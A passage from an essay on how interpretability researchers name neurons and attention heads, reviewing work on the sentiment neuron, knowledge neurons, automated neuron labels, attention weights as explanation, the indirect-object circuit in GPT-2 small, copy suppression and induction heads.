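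They suggest two ways to do better. An experimenter could make the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same sum, so that lesions would show which parts that operation depends on rather than which parts a whole game depends on. The experimenter could also start with a better theory. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one and recognise it by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Gall's method also began with a function and searched for the part that performs it, but phrenologists never said what a piece of brain would have to do to count as the organ of benevolence. An adder has an exact definition, so a candidate can be tested and rejected.

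## Neurons said to detect sentiment or store knowledge

Neuroscientists have also named parts of the brain much smaller than Broca's area, down to single cells. The best-known of these names is "grandmother cell", which means a cell that stands for one particular person or thing. It comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a lecture at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a surgeon finds and removes the thousands of cells that respond only to a patient's mother, and the patient loses all idea of a mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. People who used the term usually thought the idea of such a cell was absurd.

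In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings that looked rather like the joke. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the temporal lobes of eight people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. The researchers used them to record from cells while the patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One cell fired in response to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of anyone else. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, even in her Catwoman mask, and to her written name.

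A written name shares no visual features with a face, so Quiroga later called these cells "concept cells". He avoided "grandmother cell" because it implies that one cell stands for one person, which the recordings did not support. The Aniston cell, for example, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

The researchers could not have established that a cell responds to only one person by testing a few cells with a few pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient knows 10,000 people and things and that a cell responds to 100 of them. If the researchers show 90 of the 10,000 at random, the probability that exactly one makes the cell fire is 90 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸⁹, or about 37%. The cell would then seem to respond to only one person or thing, although it would also respond to 99 others. There are also probably many cells that respond to Aniston, because the electrodes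 picked up only about a thousand of the hundreds of millions of cells in this part of the brain. If only one cell in the whole region responded to her, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it.

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network and show the network as much text as they like, but they have still misnamed single neurons, partly for the same reasons.

### The sentiment neuron

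Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. It processed text one byte at a time and carried a running summary of 4,096 numbers from each byte to the next. They trained it only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

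The researchers then ran film reviews from IMDB through the network and trained a simple classifier, in effect a probe, on the 4,096 numbers the network held at the end of each review. The classifier told favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92.88% accuracy. Using just one of those numbers, with a cut-off between high and low, gave 92.30%. Radford and his colleagues took this to suggest that one unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

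They also held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were favourable at the positive extreme and mostly complaints at the negative one. The control was imperfect, as one sample from the negative setting opens with "Great little item" before describing the trouble of attaching it to a crib. Even so, this is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the unit affects what the network writes.

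Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that information about sentiment is in the sentiment neuron and hardly anywhere else. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all but that neuron, and on that neuron alone.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
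| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon products | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than a percentage point, and slightly raises it on the first dataset. The network therefore encodes most of its information about sentiment at least twice, once in this neuron and again across the other units. Radford's comparison could not have revealed this, because it measured only how much the other units add to this one.

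Donnelly and Roegiest's "ablation" was milder than the word suggests, because they removed the neuron only from the classifier's input. It stayed in the running network, where it could still influence the other units. They showed that a classifier can do without the neuron, but not whether the network would write equally convincing complaints without it.

They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison is unfair, since a classifier that uses 100 units has an advantage over one that uses a single unit. A single unit that nearly matches groups of 100 is still unusual. Donnelly and Roegiest found a similar unit in their own reproduction of the network, and Nvidia had found one in another, so it is not a fluke of one training run.

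Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set. Accuracy with all the final numbers fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance, while a classifier that used the average of the numbers over the whole review still reached 89.13%. Readers who see the name "sentiment neuron" are likely to think of a review's overall verdict, but the numbers at the end of a short text depend heavily on its last word. Although the shorter name survived, Radford and his colleagues had described the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment, which fits the evidence well.

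### How a fact is traced to four neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced a bolder name, "knowledge neuron", in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), a study of BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", BERT should answer "Dublin". The researchers wanted to know which of its 36,864 neurons were responsible.

1. They wrote the same fact in several ways, using about nine sentence patterns for each relation such as "capital of".
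2. For each sentence they gave every neuron an attribution score, which measures how much the neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer.
3. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one.
4. They kept only those that passed in more than 70% of the sentences, on the theory that neurons concerned with wording would drop out when the wording changed. They then moved the 70% up or down until the facts for that relation had between two and five neurons each on average.

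The score comes from a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the neuron's normal activation and P(w) the probability of "Dublin" when the researcher sets the activation to w. The score is

a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. In practice the researchers added up the slope at 20 points between zero and the normal activation. With the substitution u = αa, the integral becomes the sum of all the small changes in P as the activation rises from 0 to a, so the score equals P(a) − P(0). That is the fall in the probability of "Dublin" when someone ablates this one neuron.

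Some of the results are less surprising given how Dai and his colleagues chose the neurons. They report an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but they had tuned the procedure to return between two and five. They also report that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowers the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, but they had picked those neurons by a score that measures nearly the same thing. The controls are better evidence that the method finds neurons that matter more than most, because setting neurons chosen only for being highly active to zero lowered the probability by just 1.5%.

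The best evidence for the name comes from new sentences that the researchers collected from the web, hiding the answer in each. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the original sentence contained both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 when it contained only the first half. The average for random text was about zero. Among sentences with both halves, the neurons responded most strongly to those that called Dublin the capital and least strongly to those about enjoying a visit.

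Each fact had about four "knowledge neurons". Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Some "knowledge neurons" for Dublin may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin.

To edit a fact, Dai and his colleagues changed the fixed vector that each of the fact's neurons adds to the residual stream. They subtracted the old answer's vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same operation on random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. They reasonably called this a proof of concept.

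The name also implies that these neurons hold the fact, as an encyclopedia page does, and that someone could change the model's knowledge by editing them.

### Knowledge or habits of wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, which few people would call a fact. The method worked just as well, and it identified one neuron in BERT for the plural words in every pair of determiner and noun they tested. When they set this neuron to zero, the probability of "these" fell, as did the probability of other plural words they had not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

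It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical. People use "scattered" more often before plural nouns. Niu and his colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that the grammatical rule roughly describes the result. They propose that such neurons carry "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

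They also complain that the neurons have too little influence. Suppressing the plural neuron reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases, although it shifted many probabilities. For facts, they cite other researchers' tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and his colleagues then examined ROME, a stronger editing method that changes the weights of a whole layer of neurons. ROME nearly always changes the sentence it targets. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. A person who believed the edited statements would change both answers in each pair, so Niu and his colleagues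 think the edits changed the model's wording but not its knowledge. They blame "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning".

These examples show that the edits did not install knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about what was there before. The original model may store "toothache" and "dentist" in several places, only one of which ROME overwrote. The edit would then be inconsistent because it was incomplete, and the neurons might still be part of something that could fairly be called a knowledge store. The finding about "scattered" is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the unedited model and a neuron that the knowledge-neuron method itself selected.

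Someone could also use the grammar result against the critics, by arguing that a model that gets plurals right knows something about English, so a method that finds both facts and grammar has found two kinds of knowledge. Niu and his colleagues reject this because the neuron's behavior matches the statistics where they differ from the grammatical rule. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "knowledge" means, and a name without that word would let both sides continue with the measurements.

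### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers who edit networks usually take a successful edit as a sign that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They studied whole layers rather than individual knowledge neurons.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then copied the undisturbed activity of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, those layers carried information about it.

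Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers and measured the increase in its probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If facts are stored where tracing locates them, edits should work best there. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) rather than positive, and at most layers it was near zero. After accounting for the choice of layer, tracing results explained only another 0.1% of the variation in editing success.

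Tracing explained little partly because ROME's success varied little between layers. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and his colleagues tried except the last. But they repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information passes through the network, and editing shows where an intervention can override it. An edit can work somewhere other than where a fact is stored, so a successful edit to Dai's four neurons shows that they can affect the answer, but it is not further evidence that the fact was in them.

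### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most names for neurons are based on less evidence than this. The usual method is to run a large collection of text through the network, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ten. If all ten are about tennis, researchers label the neuron "tennis".

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for this method. Researchers think they are common because a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts. Text about tennis gives them the activations (1, 0), text about tax gives (0, 1), and text about cheese gives (0.7, 0.7). Later layers can use both numbers to tell the three apart, provided that tennis and tax rarely come up together. But the top ten passages for the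 first neuron will all be about tennis, because cheese never gets above 0.7. The label "tennis" would describe those passages correctly but omit the neuron's regular activation on text about cheese.

The choice of text can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT's final layer and used "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in the vector that represents a sentence. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

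A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have called the neuron a "song neuron". If it was then active on a passage from a novel, the researcher might have inferred that the passage was about music, which is another case of reverse inference. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The most useful part of the study is its control, in which annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been selected by a neuron, by a random direction through BERT's vectors or by chance. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were real, but they were not evidence that the neuron was a special unit, because random directions produced them about as often.

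Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to BERT placing similar sentences near one another, so that the furthest sentences in any direction tend to be alike. Unusual sentences also dominate the lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, though the illusion persisted when the researchers removed such outliers. Some of the illusion came from the annotators, because the keenest reported almost three times as many patterns per set as the most sceptical.

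The team thought some labels might be justified. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. Chance would produce about 1.7% in a single dataset and far fewer in all four.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own labels may escape the illusion because the neurons it covers each promote one particular next word, and so should behave alike in any context, and because it draws examples from a deliberately mixed collection of text. Each set of top examples came from at least two sources within the collection. This is a sensible precaution but a weak one, since an earlier study got three different answers from three sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur and leaves weaker activations to later work.

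### Labels written by language models

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many to examine by hand, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each one. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked it for an explanation. Then they had GPT-4 use the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of other text. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

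*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that scores were generally very low, with only 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scoring 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the label is bad, that the neuron is polysemantic and no short label would fit it, or that the simulator is weak. The survey notes that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the description.

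The score also depends only on when a neuron is active, not on how it affects later layers. Niu and colleagues note that Bills and his team said their method explains correlations, not mechanisms. They also note that when other researchers tested the labels in 2023, even those given with the most confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

By 2025 researchers had changed what they labelled and how they checked the labels. Many had moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that re-express a model's activity as a much longer list of directions, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. To test whether a label describes when a feature is active, some researchers replaced the numerical prediction with a yes-or-no question about whether the feature is active in a passage. Others tested whether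 the label describes the feature's effect, by turning the feature up and looking for the expected change in the model's output. The 2026 study of the "coffee" feature tested both. According to the survey, demand for causal tests like turning a feature up is growing. The survey also reports that labels vary with the prompt and the model that writes them, and are often too general.

Some labels are general because they are for general features. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of model components, labels one feature of Google's Gemma 3 12B a "word-present" detector, which responds to any real word but not to punctuation or spaces. The description rules out more interesting readings, such as tense or sentiment, so readers are unlikely to overestimate the feature.

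A network might not need training to have features like that. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. Yet in many settings, labels for the random copies' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

A likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure before a network processes it. The same word always enters as the same vector, and random weights preserve many of the similarities between vectors. An autoencoder can recover those similarities, and a language model can describe them accurately. A good score therefore shows that a label fits the text that activates a feature, but the feature may not come from anything the model learned. Scoring an untrained copy of the model the same way provides a baseline, much as the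 random directions did for BERT.

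## Attention, and the job titles given to attention heads

Researchers usually label a neuron with a subject, such as tennis or sentiment. They tend to give attention heads job titles, such as "name mover", because a head carries information from one word to another and so appears to perform a task. These titles add a second borrowed name, since designers had already called the head's calculation "attention". For several years, many researchers interpreted the weights in that calculation much as they would interpret a person's gaze.

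### From scores to weights to output

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments on heads, write the calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold a query, a key and a value for each token, three vectors that the head computes from the residual stream. The names come from databases, where a program compares a query with a set of keys and returns the value that belongs to the matching key. An attention head returns a blend of all the values instead. For one position, it works like this:

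1. The head multiplies the position's query by its own key and by the key of every earlier position, which gives each a score. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query.
2. The softmax function turns the results into weights by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total.
3. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text is "The pen is", the head is computing its output at "is", and each query has four entries, so √d_k is 2.

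| Token | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.084, 0.084) |
| pen | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (6, 0) | (0.685, 0) |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.084) |

The output is about (0.77, 0.17). "The" receives 84% of the weight, but most of the output comes from "pen", whose value vector is much longer. Dropping the contribution of "pen" would leave (0.08, 0.17), while dropping that of "The" would leave (0.69, 0.08). Researchers usually draw only the weights, so their diagram would show a thick line from "is" to "The" and a thin one to "pen".

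Even a large contribution to the head's output may not affect the model's answer, if later layers ignore it or another head duplicates it.

The table also shows what researchers call an attention sink, a token that gets a large weight but contributes little content. The weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero when no token matches its query. In many language models, much of the weight then goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. If its value vector is short, as it is for "The" in the table, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

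In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, while looking for heads that link a repeated name to the word after its first appearance. In one candidate, that word had more weight than any token except the start token, but still less than 0.1. They did not measure how much the start token contributed. Softmax has to distribute its full weight every time, so a head's attention can't lapse as a person's can. A high weight on the start token therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the beginning of the text is important to the head, as a literal reading of "attention" would suggest.

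### Whether the weights explain the answer

Early studies of transformers mapped the attention weights and found patterns that looked like grammar. Some heads linked a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", and others linked a pronoun to its noun, such as "her" to "lawyer". According to Kadem and Zheng, researchers then began to treat such maps as explanations of what a model did, although few stated the assumption that a word with a large weight must have mattered to the answer.

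In their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. They found weights very different from those a trained network had produced that still gave the same prediction. If a film review gets the same verdict whether the weight falls on "dreadful" or on "the", an attention map highlighting "dreadful" doesn't show why the network reached it. In the same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found only a weak correlation between a token's weight and other measures of its importance. Removing tokens with high weights often had little effect on the prediction, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined it.

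In a long enough text, the formula for attention allows the weights to change while a head's output stays the same. In GPT-2 small, each value vector in a head has 64 entries, and so does the head's output. A new set of weights has to reproduce the output's 64 numbers and still add up to 1, which makes 65 equations. Any text longer than 65 tokens has more weights than equations, so the weights can change in infinitely many ways without affecting the output. But the possible changes may be small, so this argument alone doesn't predict the large ones that Jain and Wallace found. They also worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

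In *Attention is not not Explanation*, also from 2019, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the altered weights separately for each input. A trained network has to use a single rule to compute its weights for all inputs, so the existence of other weights for one review doesn't show that the network could have learned to produce them. Kadem and Zheng consider their main contribution to be a distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, and faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model used. A map that highlights "dreadful" is plausible whether or not it is faithful, which only an intervention can show.

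Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg turned faithfulness into testable criteria. For example, removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should do a lot of damage, and removing the others should do little. Kadem and Zheng point out that this test assumes the parts work independently, which is false when two heads do the same job.

By 2026, the position Kadem and Zheng describe lies between the two 2019 titles. Attention weights help researchers form hypotheses about a model, which they then have to test by intervening in it. Researchers still call the calculation "attention", but the name is no longer enough reason to think that a word was important.

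### The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to"

Wang and colleagues intervened on individual heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In their main example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type.

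They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to words before converting them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 (e^3.56) in favour of the right name. They then worked backwards from the answer with path patching, a variant of activation patching. It replaces a head's output with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along one chosen route, such as the route from that head straight to the final logits.

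Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest direct effect on the logits in favor of the right name. At the final "to", they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it gave all its attention to a single name. For more than 95% of the samples, that name was among the five highest-scoring words, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads *name mover heads*. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, but the test used only names, so it could not show whether they also copy other words.

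The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" more than "John". When they patched four heads in layers 7 and 8, the name movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary". They called these four *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. These heads change where the name movers put their weight by changing their queries, rather than lowering John's score directly.

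Further patches separated two kinds of information in what these heads write. One identifies the repeated name, and the other identifies the place where it first appeared. The researchers found that a simple sum predicts the logit difference well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Each term is 1 when the head's output comes from the original sentence and −1 when it comes from a sentence that reverses that piece of information. The name term is 0 when the name is unrelated. With both reversed, the sum is −3.30 and the experiment gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The place has more than twice the effect of the name, so these heads mostly point to a position in the sentence. The word "inhibition" describes the result for John but not how the heads mostly produce it.

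Later descriptions often lose the distinction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong answer, which is defensible as a summary of the outcome. According to a GPT-5 answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the heads identify the subject's name and "actively suppress its logit". This gets the mechanism wrong, because the search for heads that act directly on the logits had found large effects only in the last few layers, after the S-inhibition heads. The word "inhibition" may have encouraged the mistake, but the answer also credits the circuit to Anthropic, although most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research, so the mistake may just reflect poor recall of the work.

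The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the right name into the output, and the researchers called eight of them *backup name mover heads*. All eight were already active before the knockout, although "backup" suggests they were idle. Four closely resembled name movers. Two gave "Mary" and "John" equal weight and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one appeared to follow the subjects of clauses. The researchers admit that they drew the group's boundary arbitrarily, by including heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%.

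"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that the model may have learned backup name mover heads because dropout switched off random parts of it during training. The name "backup" fits that guess, but the evidence shows only that these heads compensate when the name movers are missing. They could do so without having developed for that purpose.

The full account covers 26 heads in seven classes. When the researchers removed all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model had similar effects when the researchers chose the heads at random or removed a whole class. But an automated search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so the titles were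 little help in identifying what the circuit was missing.

The account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When they inserted another mention of John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. They concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

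### "Negative name mover" becomes "copy suppression"

Two heads, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, had puzzled Wang and colleagues because they made the right answer less likely. Like the name movers, they attended to names, but they lowered the model's score for whichever name they attended to. The researchers called them *negative name movers* and speculated that they help the model "hedge", so that it is less confident when it is wrong.

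McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 7 of layer 10 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about John and Mary. They describe what it does in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head gives a large weight to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

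In the sentence about the drink, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, and the head lowers the score of "Mary" in the same way. But here the repeated word is the right answer, while in the proverb it was wrong. The head seemed "negative" because the researchers had studied a task in which copying an earlier word always gives the right answer, and it seemed to be about names because the answers were all names. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistor" had the same problem, since it was named after the only game that revealed its effect.

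McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's own weights. For 84.7% of the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary, giving weight to a token put that same token among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 95.7%, the token that the model was about to predict was the one that would draw the most weight. The researchers then built a restricted version of the head that could do nothing except these two things. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal with the restricted head (D₁) and with the head replaced by its average output (D₂). The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

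1 − D₁ / D₂ = 76.9%

That leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained, and the calculation includes only the head's direct effect on the output. But it covers text of every kind, whereas the evidence for the old name came from 15 sentence templates.

Unlike the old name, "copy suppression" implies that the head should also act on words other than names. On web text, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small stopped the model from repeating "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine" where other words came next. A head that suppresses copying should also respond to repeated sequences of random tokens, where the obvious prediction is that the sequence will continue as before. On such sequences, the same head lowered the score of the expected token more than any other head in the model. Olsson and colleagues had earlier noticed heads that behave this way and listed them as a separate type. "Copy suppression"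 therefore covers behaviour that researchers had labelled separately in two different tasks.

The name also partly explains the backups. If a head lowers a word's score only when earlier heads predict that word, then knocking out the name movers should also stop the head from lowering the score of "Mary", which offsets some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads recover some of the rest by giving more weight to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

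The evidence is thinner for other models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best fitted the weight pattern were among the three that most opposed the right answer in the sentences about names. The researchers found weaker examples in the Pythia models, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism in either case.

The researchers also considered the name "calibration heads". Removing the direct effect of head 7 of layer 10 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the original guess about hedging may have been partly right. But the head could have developed to stop indiscriminate copying, with better calibration as a side effect. The name would have implied that calibration was the head's purpose, and the researchers had evidence only of its effects.

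### What induction heads were credited with

The sentence about the drink also involves induction heads, the best-known attention heads. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "sat" therefore contains the information that "cat" came before it, and the induction head can match this to the second "cat".

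In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain that they named induction heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which a person expects a past pattern to hold again. Their definition is much narrower. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score.

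The researchers then proposed that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in large language models, which is the improvement that comes from material in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Induction heads and a sharp improvement in in-context learning appeared at the same point in training, and changes to a model's design that shifted one also shifted the other. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers called it "preliminary and indirect".

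Other writers sometimes dropped the caution. The 2024 review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that the heads are "assumed critical" for in-context learning, but adds that the theory needs more ablation studies.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output carries information about which task the prompt requires. To find these heads, they gave a model ten solved examples of a task, such as naming the capital of a country, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hid the task, and inserted the recorded output of one head at a time. If the right answer became more likely, that head had supplied information about the task.

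In seven models, no head was in the top 2% both as an induction head and as a carrier of information about the task. In the others, the two groups overlapped by only 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing the strongest induction heads would also remove some heads that carried information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of induction heads and function-vector heads, this time sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy on new tasks only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, so the early work on small models may have been a poor guide to larger ones.

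But Olsson and colleagues had measured something else, so the result doesn't simply refute theirs. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, and they openly chose this measure over accuracy on tasks with a few examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure on models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models grew. They think most of the apparent contradiction arose because researchers used "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

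Researchers still use the name "induction head", and nobody disputes its narrow definition. The larger claim now covers only the use of earlier text in general prediction. The name may have made the original claim easier to accept, since people ordinarily use "induction" to mean something closer to working out a task from ten examples than to repeating "sat" after "cat". Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, while no head changed in the other direction.

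Even the narrow definition does not determine what an induction head contributes to a particular task. Wang and colleagues found two heads that met it, but the sentence about the drink doesn't require them to repeat the word after "John". They helped supply the S-inhibition heads with the position where "John" first appeared, which is part of the pointer described above. Researchers had named induction heads for a different function.

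### Sorting heads by stages of human thought

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts several dozen named kinds of head into four stages drawn from research on human problem solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing an expression. It places name movers under identification and induction heads under reasoning. The last stage includes a "coherence head" and a "faithfulness head".

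Zheng and colleagues defend the comparison partly by appealing to the word "head", writing that a head resembles the brain "as its name suggests". In a transformer, "head" means one of several parallel calculations whose results a layer combines, so the word isn't evidence that a head resembles a brain. They also cite evidence such as studies in which language models showed humanlike effects in memory and reasoning, but those studies mostly concern whole models, which could behave like people even if none of their heads corresponded to a stage of thought.

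The survey also turns the vocabulary of queries and keys into a conversation. To explain how a model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer, Zheng and colleagues have the query vector ask "Are you the correct label?" and each key reply with its letter. This teaches the calculation clearly, but the head only multiplies two lists of numbers at this step.

The survey's account of the sentence about two names has a more serious problem. It has the name movers first carry both names to the end of the sentence, then the inhibition heads suppress "John", and then an "amplification head" boost "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. The S-inhibition heads are in earlier layers than the name movers, which rely on them to select "Mary". The name movers then write "Mary" into the output themselves. None of the circuit's seven classes of heads is an amplification head. The survey's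 order fits its scheme, in which identification comes before reasoning and expression comes last, though its researchers say that a model can return to an earlier stage. The scheme may have influenced how they described the circuit, or they may have misread it for some other reason.

The survey also keeps the name "negative name mover", although it cites the work that replaced it with "copy suppression". According to the survey, this head prevents information about a name from reaching the end of the sentence, but in the 2022 experiments the head acted at the end of the sentence, where it made the model less likely to predict the name it attended to. The survey also lists an unrelated "negative head", which favours the answer "no" to yes-or-no questions.

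Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their categories "may not be perfectly orthogonal" and that the stages may overlap. They also note that researchers have tested most circuits on narrow tasks and found many of the heads in only a few models. Overlap is a problem for any classification, but a problem more specific to this one is that it lists job titles with very different support side by side. Some are based on a correlation between a head's activity and true answers, and others on patching particular paths through the model.

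### Four kinds of evidence for a title

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates the kinds of evidence that researchers use when they assign a role to a head. Philip Quirke works at the company Martian, and he completed the study in June 2026. The four kinds are:

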